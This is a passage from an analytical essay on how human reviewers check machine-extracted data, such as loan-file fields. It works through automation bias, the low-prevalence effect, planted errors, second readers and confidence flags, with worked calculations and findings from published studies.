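Macnamara (2026), in a commentary on using language models to extract research data, suggests further study of automation bias. If this bias strongly affected data extraction, we would expect more errors to survive when Claude filled in the table than when a colleague did. In Gartlehner's study, slightly fewer survived. But a more accurate first extraction could have hidden some excess trust, as in the last row of the invented table. The study is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

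Anchoring should do the most harm where the source is open to interpretation. A reviewer who sees the occupation code for a nurse next to a vague job description can easily persuade herself that it fits. A pre-filled 4,850.00 seems less likely to make her misread a clearly printed 4,350.00 if she actually looks at it. The Swedish figures partly support this, since verification removed a smaller share of the errors in industry codes than in the much simpler relationship codes.

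But the errors in the relationship codes are also hard to explain by anchoring alone. These codes left little room for interpretation, yet the verifiers still missed nearly half the errors. The numbers are small, but the most likely reason is that the verifiers didn't look closely at those answers.

The American death certificate data suggest the same thing. Verifiers could see the first coder's code both in 1973 and in the later study, but they reported far more errors in the later study, when they no longer had the time pressure and others reviewed their work. If seeing a code were enough to make people agree with it, changing the working conditions should have made less difference. However, Harris and French had also changed the rules about ambiguous cases, which accounts for part of the increase.

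Clinicians with prefilled values spent 3.6 minutes on a patient instead of 9.4, and they were more accurate. The time saving fits the idea that people read less but doesn't prove it, because some of it came from not having to type or search. Reading less of the document is a problem only when the reviewer skips the relevant part. That would produce errors like the many missed items in Gartlehner's study. Those were just as common when a person had filled in the table, so reviewers seem to read less when the table is already full, whoever filled it in.

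On this evidence, insufficient reading seems to be the main cause of missed errors in printed fields, and anchoring probably contributes in fields that need judgement. None of these studies separates the causes properly. To separate them, researchers would have to plant the same wrong values for everyone, tell some reviewers that a colleague had entered them and others that software had, and record which parts of the document each reviewer looked at. If reviewers looked at the right figure and still accepted the wrong one, that would be evidence for anchoring.

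### Answering first, then seeing the machine's value

All three causes depend on the reviewer seeing the machine's value before forming her own answer. Some research teams therefore have a person extract the data first, then use the model's answer as a second opinion.

For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), people found and recorded all 2,507 comparisons between AI and other scientific methods, taken from 268 papers. GPT-4 then went through each paper, listed the comparisons it could find, collected the evidence and checked the recorded numbers against it. When the model's results differed from the record, a person decided. Manso and colleagues call this "manual-first, LLM-second" and say they chose it to avoid automation bias.

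*Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* reports that two reviewers extracted the data independently and consulted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only after they had finished. The stated reason was to reduce the risk from hallucinations.

Neither team tested whether the order made a difference, so these examples don't show that the precaution works. There is a little evidence that a late second opinion finds human errors. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) compared people's decisions about which studies to include in a review with those of language models. The models flagged some studies that people had wrongly rejected and that the review would otherwise have lost. The researchers recommend such double checks, especially for novices and small teams, but add that nobody has yet measured the benefit. Deciding whether a study is relevant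 is also a different task from copying a number.

Having the person enter values first prevents the model's answer from influencing them, but the model can still be shown their entry. In the procedure that Manso and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to say whether it agreed with the human entry. This is confirm-or-correct review by a model, which worked badly when Stewart-Evans and colleagues tried it. A lender can avoid this by having the software extract values without access to the typist's entries.

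Answering first is then the same as blind re-keying, with the typist as her own adjudicator. She types 4350, the screen shows her that the software has 4,850.00, and she looks again and decides. She can now make two different mistakes. She may give up a right answer because the software disagrees, or she may insist on a wrong one. Write g for the share of conflicts in which she gives up a right answer, and k for the share in which she keeps a wrong one. With m, c and h as before, and leaving aside the rare cases in which both entries are wrong in different ways,

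residual error rate when the person answers first = mc + m(1 − c)g + (1 − m)hk

In the loan files, she repeats 30 of the software's errors, has the right value in 270 fields where the software is wrong, and makes her own errors in about 148. If g and k are both 2%, about 38 wrong values remain, the same number as with a separate adjudicator.

| She gives up a right answer in (g) | She keeps a wrong answer in (k) | Wrong values left |
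|---|---|---|
| 2% of conflicts | 2% of conflicts | about 38 |
| 20% | 2% | about 87 |
| 2% | 20% | about 65 |
| 43% | 2% | about 149 |

She would have to give up a right answer in about 43% of the conflicts before the result was as bad as confirm-or-correct review by someone who catches half the errors. That seems unlikely for a clearly printed amount, because she can look at the slip again. It seems more plausible for a question such as whether a regular deposit counts as salary, where the software's answer might make her doubt a sound judgement.

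The calculation assumes that she gives her first answer as carefully as she would if no second one were coming. If she knows the software's value will appear a moment later, she may type something quickly and rely on the comparison. The lender would then see more conflicts.

Having the reviewer answer before she sees the software's value also leaves a better record than confirm-or-correct review, because the log holds her first answer, the software's value and her final choice. If someone else checks a sample of the disagreements against the document, the lender can work out how often she replaced a correct answer with the software's wrong one. That rate directly measures her susceptibility to the software's errors.

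With the reversed order, the reviewer has to find and type every value herself, which uses up most of the time that prefilled boxes save. A lender could use this order only for the few fields that the loan decision depends on, such as income, and let reviewers confirm or correct the rest.

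## Do reviewers miss more when errors become rare?

As extraction software improves, reviewers see fewer wrong values. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. If this effect also applies to document review, reviewers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors as the software improves.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). They showed people jumbles of overlapping, see-through photographs of objects, a little like airport X-rays, and asked whether one of the objects was a tool. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture had no tool.

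Psychologists already knew that people miss rare signals during long periods of monitoring, but in those experiments the signal disappeared after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work, the image stays up until the person moves on. Checking a pay slip is more like screening than like those experiments, because the reviewer can look at the pay slip for as long as they want.

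### A stricter standard or a shorter search

A person can miss a tool because she can't tell it from the clutter, or because she wants more evidence before she says "tool". Signal detection theory separates the two. Its measure of how well she can tell targets from everything else is sensitivity, written d′. Its measure of how much evidence she demands is the criterion, written c. Take H as the share of targets she reports and F as the share of target-free pictures in which she reports a target anyway (false alarms). Then

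d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If she becomes stricter, both hits and false alarms fall, so c rises and d′ stays put. If the targets become harder to see, hits fall without a matching fall in false alarms, and d′ drops.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports a similar experiment and gives the figures for a calculation. Ten people looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit in 1,400 pictures. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas.

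| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity stays the same, while the criterion gets steadily stricter. The sensitivities match so closely partly by luck, because each false-alarm rate is based on only about four to seven false alarms. But in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of data, 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professional screeners and radiologists shifted their criterion about as much as novices did.

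The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the studies set the low prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, the range a reviewer would face with good extraction software.

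Becoming stricter as targets become rarer makes sense for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. She should report a target only if what she sees is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely with a target as without one, where p is the prevalence. That ratio is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. This rule applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For a lender they aren't, since a false suspicion leads to a second look at the slip and a missed error may lead to a bad loan. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false suspicion, the ratio at 1% prevalence goes back to 1.

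The criterion describes only how a person judges an item she has looked at. When targets are rare, she may also stop looking sooner. The usual account of the effect therefore has two thresholds, one for calling an item a target and one for giving up the search, and holds that rarity shifts both. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, people answered about a quarter of a second faster in the searches leading up to a missed tool than in those leading up to one they found.

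Researchers still disagree about how much early stopping matters. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against it for searches of moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50% and attribute most of the problem to attention drifting from the task. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer with too strict a standard for reporting errors needs a reason to flag doubtful fields, while one whose attention has drifted isn't weighing any evidence.

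### Seeing the tool and pressing the wrong key

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses happened because people saw the tool but pressed the wrong key. After dozens of pictures without a tool, a person is ready to press "absent" and may press it just as she notices the hammer. They gave ten other people the same pictures and an extra key that reversed the answer to the previous picture.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
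|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools, much like the first group. They used the key almost only to correct misses. So at 2% prevalence, people had noticed well over half of the tools they at first failed to report. Signal detection figures can't show this, because they are calculated only from the answers, and a hasty "absent" is counted the same as a considered one.

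Fleck and Mitroff went further than their data allow in concluding that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people in the group, a real increase of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The replies limited the finding to easy searches. Chen and Howe (2016) write in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that hasty key presses explain the extra misses when there are few items and the target stands out. In harder searches, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people still missed rare targets at a high rate, even when they could correct an answer or had to confirm it. Wolfe's group had also tried penalising people for answering too fast, and misses stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people may have waited before starting to search, or that watching the clock may have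 been a second task.

Checking a clear amount on a pay slip is closer to the easy searches. A reviewer pressing Enter through a column of correct values can accept 4,850.00 and notice a moment later that the 8 is wrong. If the form has already moved on, she needs a quick way back. A key that reopens the previous field is very easy to add, but it won't help with a field she never looked at properly.

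### Mammograms, baggage and faces

The best test under working conditions comes from a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an added case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

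The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false-positive rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that chance could explain.

Prevalence wasn't the only difference, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. A stricter standard alone also doesn't explain the figures. If sensitivity had stayed at its laboratory level, a standard strict enough to lower false positives from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to only about 17%, by the formulas above. Something else caused the additional misses, perhaps shorter looks or ordinary interruptions. An earlier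 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, although a later reanalysis found that their confidence ratings had shifted.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that airport staff also miss more targets when targets are rare. In data from a baggage-screening game, detection varied with how often each kind of illegal item appeared, which matters for documents too. Of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of those, but 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the research paper on these data, found that detection closely followed the logarithm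 of an item's frequency.

Players of that game met plenty of targets overall but missed the particular kinds they hardly ever saw, so a general expectation of finding nothing can't explain the result. Similarly, a loan reviewer who corrects misread digits every day may still overlook an amount stated in thousands if she last saw one two months ago. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise because players had little practice with them, and that would apply to the reviewer too.

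The evidence is more mixed for matching faces to identity documents, which is part of many customer checks. In an experiment by Papesh and colleagues, which Caruso and colleagues describe, people compared pairs of unfamiliar faces. They missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Papesh and colleagues thought people had learned from this feedback how rare mismatches were.

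Across the search experiments, too, feedback after every picture was associated with a larger shift in the criterion. Most of that feedback is "correct, nothing there", which repeatedly confirms that there is nothing to find. A lender's reviewer seldom learns whether a value she accepted was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much more she misses when errors are rare. But the effect doesn't depend on feedback alone, since Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still saw misses triple. They did tell people at the start of each block how common tools would be.

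By contrast, when a category becomes rare, people sorting things without feedback sometimes start to include borderline cases that they would have left out before. A reviewer who hasn't seen an error all morning might start to "correct" harmless differences such as "Ltd" for "Limited". Experiments on visual search haven't consistently found this widening of categories.

### Checking a field takes less searching

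In a visual search, the person doesn't know where the target is or whether there is one, and has to decide when to stop looking. A reviewer of a form goes to a box, finds the matching figure on the slip and compares the two. When the figure has an obvious place, she has hardly any search to cut short. If she looks at both figures, a printed 4,350.00 differs so clearly from 4,850.00 that she should report the error even if she needs strong evidence to report one.

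This suggests that when errors are rare, reviewers checking fields miss more of them mainly because they look less, glancing at the box and skipping the slip. The effect should then be smaller than in the search experiments for reviewers who look at every field. Clear print and a known location don't help reviewers who skip the looking.

Some fields do involve a search, such as an empty commission box or a total of salary deposits from six months of bank statements. As with the baggage pictures, the reviewer is looking for something that may not be there, and a reviewer used to good software is most likely to stop early on these fields. The other threshold affects fields that need judgement. If a deposit might be salary, a reviewer who expects the software to be right will want stronger evidence before she overrules it.

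Recent experiments with AI systems are relevant to this question but don't answer it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied the number of a system's errors people saw from one to five, but it measured how much they would bid to use the system, not how many errors they caught. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Roughly a quarter of the ratings contained a planted error. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The share of errors was the same throughout, so the study can't show whether reviewers miss more when errors are rarer.

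It does show that common errors can be easy to miss. By the formula above, the experts' sensitivity was about 1.1, compared with 3.7 for people looking for tools. The experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off on the rating scale, but only 29% of those two points off. In fields that need judgement, reviewers may therefore miss many errors even when errors are common.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) varied the prevalence that people experienced in paid contests on a medical labelling platform. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. Two thirds of the pictures were the real work, and 20% of those showed blasts. The rest were test pictures with known answers, mixed in at random. Participants received feedback and prize money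 only for the test pictures.

For some participants, 20% of the test pictures showed blasts, and for others, 50% did. Individuals in the 20% group missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. Those in the 50% group missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, though the real work was the same for both groups. This is good evidence that what people expect to find depends on what they have recently been shown, including planted material. However, the participants were not checking a machine's answers, and one cell in five is far from rare by a lender's standards.

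### Better software with a less watchful reviewer

Suppose a lender replaces its software, and the share of wrong values among 30,000 fields falls from 5% to 0.5%. Its reviewers become less watchful, and their detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. They make no false corrections.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 1,500 (5%) | 150 (0.5%) |
| Caught | 1,200 (80%) | 75 (50%) |
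| Wrong after review | 300 (1%) | 75 (0.25%) |
| Fields reviewed for each error caught | 25 | 400 |

The final data contain a quarter as many errors as before, even though the reviewers now miss half of the errors the software makes. If they had stayed as watchful as before, 30 wrong values would have remained instead of 75, so their reduced attention left 45 more errors in the lender's data. The change of software prevented far more errors than that. Even with no checking, the data would have contained 0.5% errors, half the previous rate after review.

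A smaller improvement leaves less room. If the new software gets 2% of fields wrong and the detection rate drops to 40%, then 360 wrong values remain, which is more than the original 300. In general, better software makes the final data worse only when

p₂(1 − d₂) > p₁(1 − d₁)

where p is the prevalence, d the detection rate, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. For this lender, that can't happen once the software's own error rate is below 1%, the residual error rate it started with.

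In the 2% example, the share of errors missed triples, which is a steeper rise than the main experiments would suggest. When Fleck and Mitroff made tools five times rarer, the share missed didn't quite double. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made them 50 times rarer, and the share missed rose about fourfold, so the number of missed tools per 1,000 pictures fell from 35 to 3. The baggage game is a possible exception. Players missed the rarest items at about nine times the rate of the common ones, which appeared at least six or seven times as often. A lender should therefore worry less about its overall error rate falling than about particular kinds of error becoming so rare that nobody looks for them.

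A stricter standard also reduces false alarms, a benefit the table leaves out. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rare. At the higher rate, reviewers would wrongly suspect about 209 of the 29,850 correct values under the new software, and at the lower rate about 18. Some of these suspicions would lead to false corrections, but most wouldn't, because a reviewer who suspects a value usually looks again before changing it.

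The last row of the table shows the main difficulty with keeping everyone on review. A person who reads 400 fields to find one error, and will probably never find out if she misses it, has little motivation to keep looking carefully.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers looking

Airports give their screeners something to find. Threat image projection, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes as common worldwide, adds recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags. It raises the prevalence of threats, and screeners get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. A lender could plant wrong values among its extracted fields in the same way. (Planted errors can also serve to measure reviewers, which is a separate use.)

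Wolfe and colleagues also tested short bursts of frequent targets. They showed people 1,000 baggage pictures without feedback, 2% of which had a target. They interspersed ten short blocks of 40 pictures, half of which had a target, and gave feedback on every answer in those blocks. People no longer missed a larger share of targets in the rare-target pictures than in the short blocks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only remedy the group tried that worked. Forcing people to slow down and having two people search together did not.

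The gain came mostly from people applying a looser standard, so false alarms also rose. Later studies with cervical-smear readers and airport screeners also found some improvement in sensitivity. But the benefit fades within a few dozen pictures, and the short blocks add substantially to the work. In the original experiment, they added 400 pictures to 1,000.

Spreading the known targets through the work may be more practical. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattered test pictures with feedback also reduced misses. When people looked for two different targets, however, the benefit for each depended on how often that target appeared in the tests. Wolfe's group had seen something similar with decoys. Frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a frequent water bottle didn't help them find a rare gun.

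If all the errors a lender plants are misread digits, reviewers will probably learn to look for misread digits. To keep them alert to other errors, such as net pay in the gross pay box, a wrong pay period or an invented employer, the lender has to plant those too, and plant the rarest kinds more often than they naturally occur.

It is less clear whether planting is the best use of a reviewer's time. Chen and Howe compared it, at equal workload, with double reading, in which two people examine every picture and a third settles disagreements. With planting, only one person read each picture, and the time saved went to extra pictures that always contained a target. These raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, and the readers knew why. In the first experiment, with letters as targets, hits probably rose, and there was weak evidence of better sensitivity. In the second, with fuzzy discs that imitated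 tumours, hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity didn't improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Their explanation for the difference is encouraging for printed amounts. When targets are easy to tell from the background, people who apply a looser standard find more of them without raising many more false alarms. A reviewer who suspects a wrong digit can check it in seconds. When she has to judge whether a deposit counts as salary, however, planted errors may just make her overrule the software more often, both rightly and wrongly.

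The number of planted errors depends on the prevalence the lender wants. To raise it from p to q among N fields, it needs

N(q − p)/(1 − q)

extra wrong fields. In the hypothetical loan files, going from 1% to 5% takes about 1,260, while going to 50%, as in the short blocks, takes 29,400, which nearly doubles the work. None of the experiments shows how much a rise from 1% to 5% would help. The meta-analysis found that larger gaps in prevalence went with larger shifts, so the gain would presumably be smaller than in studies that went up to 44% or 50%.

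Reviewers should get feedback only on the planted errors. Showing "correct" after each accepted field would give them the constant confirmation that seems to make people stricter. The lender also has to keep planted values out of real decisions. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official report. Altering an income in a live loan file is riskier, because the wrong figure will remain if the reviewer misses it and the program fails to restore the original, so it is safer to use old files with known answers.

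### A second reader when errors are rare

If two reviewers work independently and each misses 30% of errors at random, together they should miss only 9%. *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses are nearly random when the target is clearly visible, whereas people tend to miss the same faint targets each time. But when Wolfe's group had two people search the same pictures for rare targets, the pair did no better than the better of the two, perhaps because both had learned to expect no target.

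Epping and colleagues show that taking a majority vote can increase misses when people share the expectation that targets are rare. In one of the laboratory experiments they reanalysed, only 10% of the cells were blasts. Individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the majority answer of seven people missed even more. If each person is right with probability r, the majority of three is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which is lower than r whenever r is below one half. A lender that relies on the majority answer of several reviewers, all used to accurate software, could have the same problem on difficult fields.

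Epping and colleagues got better results in their field experiment by asking participants how likely each cell was to be a blast. The researchers could then use the test pictures to correct for their tendency to guess too low. When 20% of the test pictures showed blasts, nine people's corrected estimates missed about 9% of the blasts, compared with 28% for their yes-or-no votes. Few lenders could afford to have nine people judge each data field.

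Blind re-keying avoids the problem in another way, because the typist never has to say whether anything is wrong. She reads the slip and types 4350 whether or not the software has the right value, so she can't default to "no error" or learn from the screen how rarely the software fails. She can still become bored and careless, but her errors will usually show up as mismatches. The experiments on prevalence didn't include re-keying, so this argument is based on how the protocol works.

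The adjudicator, however, learns how often the software is wrong. In the earlier example, with a 1% error rate, the software was wrong in about 65% of the fields that reached her. If the software's error rate falls to 0.1%, or 30 wrong values, and the typist's stays the same, about 177 fields go to adjudication. The typist is wrong in 150 of them and the software in only 27, or 15%, so the adjudicator may come to expect a typing error.

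If she still settles 98% of the differences correctly, about 7 wrong values remain. If she sides with the software out of habit in half of those 27 cases, about 20 remain. An ordinary reviewer who catches half of the 30 errors would leave 15.

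## Do confidence scores draw attention away from unflagged fields?

A reviewer who has to read 400 fields to find one error would work more efficiently if she knew where errors were likely. Many extraction systems therefore flag fields with low confidence scores, using a colour or a warning sign. The flags should help her catch errors in those fields, but she may check the unflagged fields less carefully, and some of those will also contain errors.

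### Where a confidence score comes from

Older recognition software compares each shape on the page with a set of known characters and scores the possible matches. If a smudged digit gets 0.55 for an 8 and 0.45 for a 3, the software enters the 8 with a low score. Speech recognition software can do much the same with sounds. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) used a dictation system that lists competing words for each stretch of speech, with probabilities that add up to 1. The chosen word's probability is its confidence score. The list can include the possibility that the speaker said nothing at that point, so the system can also mark a gap where a word may be missing. Software that reads loan forms could similarly mark an empty commission box where a value may be missing.

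A language model writes its answer in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each one, given the page and the text so far. The designers must combine these token probabilities into one score for the field. Suppose the model writes 4350.00 as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.999. Multiplying them gives a score of 0.96, taking the lowest gives 0.97, and averaging gives 0.99. Multiplying also gives long values lower scores. An address of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, scores only 0.82, so addresses would make up much of the list of flagged fields.

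A value copied from the wrong line can still get a high confidence score, because once the model starts copying net pay into the gross pay field, it assigns each remaining digit a probability close to 1.

Another way to score confidence is to run the extraction several times and use the share of runs that agree. This exposes errors that appear in some runs but not others. Gartlehner's group ran Claude twice on the same ten drug trials, and comparing the runs would have flagged at least five of the six errors in the first run. Six errors are too few to give a reliable rate, though, and repetition can't expose a mistake the model makes every time.

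The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for one. But the score, like the extracted data, is text generated by the same model that may have made the error.

### Calibrated scores can still be useless

Scores are calibrated if they match the actual share of right values, so that 95% of the fields that score 0.95 are right. Lonkar recommends measuring this in two ways. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong value with a score of 0.95 adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, while a right one adds only 0.0025. The other measure, expected calibration error, sorts the fields into bands by score:

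expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of fields in the band) × |accuracy − average score|

A lender needs calibrated scores to decide which fields are worth checking. In Lonkar's rule, q is the probability that a value is right, r is the share of reviewed fields that are still wrong, b is the cost of a check and L is the loss from an error. Checking pays if

q < 1 − r − b/L

Suppose a check costs 0.50 and leaves 0.2% of fields wrong. If a wrong phone number costs the lender 10, the phone number field is worth checking only when its score is below about 0.95. If a wrong income costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.9975. A single threshold for the whole form would therefore be too strict for some fields and too lax for others.

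A calibration figure can look good despite a serious fault when almost all the values are right. Suppose the software flags 1,500 of the 30,000 fields in the hypothetical loan files, and the flagged fields contain 210 of the 300 errors.

| | Fields | Errors | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 210 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Unflagged | 28,500 | 90 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The unflagged fields contain 90 errors, although an average confidence score of 99.9% implies only about 29. The expected calibration error is still only half a percentage point. Lonkar warns that this measure can conceal poor calibration in subgroups, and recommends reporting it separately by document type and field importance.

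Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful flags. If the software gave every field a score of 0.99, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 99% of the values are right, but they wouldn't help the reviewer decide where to look. She needs flags with high coverage, meaning that the flagged fields contain a large share of all the errors. In the example, coverage is 70%.

### How much coverage do flags need?

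If flags cover a share s of the errors, then

detection rate = s × (detection rate on flagged errors) + (1 − s) × (detection rate on unflagged errors)

Suppose that a reviewer without flags catches 50% of the errors everywhere. With flags, she catches 80% of the flagged errors and 20% of the others. For the 300 errors in the loan files, the results are:

| Share of errors flagged | Detection rate | Flagged errors missed | Unflagged errors missed | Wrong values left |
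|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 50% | – | 150 | 150 |
| 30% | 38% | 18 | 168 | 186 |
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 70% | 62% | 42 | 72 | 114 |
| 90% | 74% | 54 | 24 | 78 |

Flags help this reviewer only if they cover more than half of the errors. At 70% coverage, they reduce wrong values from 150 to 114, but 72 of those are in unflagged fields.

The coverage needed to break even depends on how far detection rises on flagged errors and falls on the others:

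break-even coverage = fall ÷ (fall + rise)

Here both changes are 30 points, which gives one half. If detection on unflagged errors didn't fall, flags would help at any coverage, and 70% coverage would leave 87 wrong values.

The low-prevalence effect is one reason to expect a fall in attention to unflagged fields. In the example, about one flagged field in seven is wrong, compared with one unflagged field in 317 and one field in 100 overall. Errors are therefore about three times rarer among the unflagged fields than in a review without flags. With experience, the reviewer may become less watchful there, even if nobody tells her to trust the software.

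### Flags can be accurate and still cover few errors

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) shows how small a share of errors flags can cover. The study used software that looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and deferred to a person when its score fell in a middle range between "animal" and "no animal". It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. It was right on only 57.7% of those, compared with 97.8% of the rest, so it was good at picking out difficult pictures. But these figures imply about 550 errors among the deferred photographs and about 3,300 among the others, which means the flags covered only about 14% of the errors. This was mainly because the researchers had limited deferral to about 1% of photographs to save human effort.

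Confidence scores still miss errors in more recent speech software. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) combines an analysis of modern speech recognition models with a study of 36 users. The scores were related to accuracy, but flagging words with low scores often missed errors or flagged many correct words. Lowering the score below which words are flagged reduces false flags but misses more errors.

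*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed figures from machine translation. It tested three sets of highlights on English texts that software had translated into Italian and Dutch. One set came from a separate model trained on errors that people had marked. Another came from the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its token probabilities varied across ten runs with random parts of the network switched off. The third marked passages that at least two of three professional translators had changed, to approximate the best possible highlights.

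Sarti and colleagues then checked how much of the text edited by other translators, who saw no highlights, fell inside each set.

| Highlights from | Share of Italian edits covered | Share of Dutch edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Three professional translators | 55% | 40% |
| The model's own uncertainty | 37% | 31% |
| A model trained on marked errors | 35% | 24% |
| Random words | 18% | 19% |

Both automatic methods did better than chance but covered well under half of the edits. Even the professionals' highlights covered only about half of what their colleagues changed. Edits are an imperfect substitute for errors, because translators also change wording that isn't wrong. An amount copied from a pay slip is either right or wrong, so flags might do better there.

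The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, and the uncertainty method highlighted all of them. This probably overstates how well the method finds a model's own mistakes, because the planted errors weren't in the model's original translation and the model may well have assigned them low probability. A lender that tested its flags only on planted errors could overestimate what share of real errors they catch for the same reason.

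These figures come from speech, photographs and translation, so a lender would have to measure the coverage rate for pay slips on its own documents.

### Underlined words in dictated text

Vertanen and Kristensson tested directly whether people miss more errors when the software hasn't marked them. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs and then clicked on the errors in the transcript. The program corrected each error immediately, so the experiment measured how well people found errors. In one condition, words with low confidence scores had a red underline, which was darker for lower scores. In the other, the transcript had no marks.

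The software got 8.5% of the words wrong. The researchers could use its confidence scores to identify which errors in the unmarked transcripts would have been underlined.

| | Caught without underlining | Caught with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with low scores (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with high scores (not visibly underlined) | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The improvement on underlined errors was statistically significant. The paper's abstract presents the 11-point fall on the other errors as a finding, but it was not significant (p = 0.085). With only 16 people, the fall could be due to chance, but the experiment was also too small to rule out a real one.

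The rise and fall are equal, so underlining breaks even when it covers half the errors. The overall detection rate implies that it covered roughly 60%, just enough for a small gain. The three-point difference in overall detection wasn't significant either. Underlining didn't save time. People took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with it and 9.0 seconds without, a difference that chance could also explain. They made slightly fewer wrong clicks with underlining, so they weren't clicking on everything red.

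A reviewer of loan files would see far fewer errors than one word in twelve. The people in this experiment had also just spoken the text and had to check the transcript from memory, while a loan reviewer has the document in front of her.

### Boxes on mammograms

The clearest evidence of a fall comes from a task with rare targets. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), people with no radiology training looked for cancers that the researchers had added to real mammograms. Each experiment had 24 participants. Some experiments used a red box to imitate computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists.

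In the first experiment, without boxes, people missed 10.2% of the cancers when 2% of the pictures had one. In the second, a box surrounded the cancer in 60% of the pictures that had one, was in the wrong place in 20% and was missing from the other 20%. The researchers told people that the box would probably mark any cancer but could be wrong or missing. People missed 5.6% of the cancers when the box surrounded them, 14.8% when it was elsewhere and 25.8% when there was no box.

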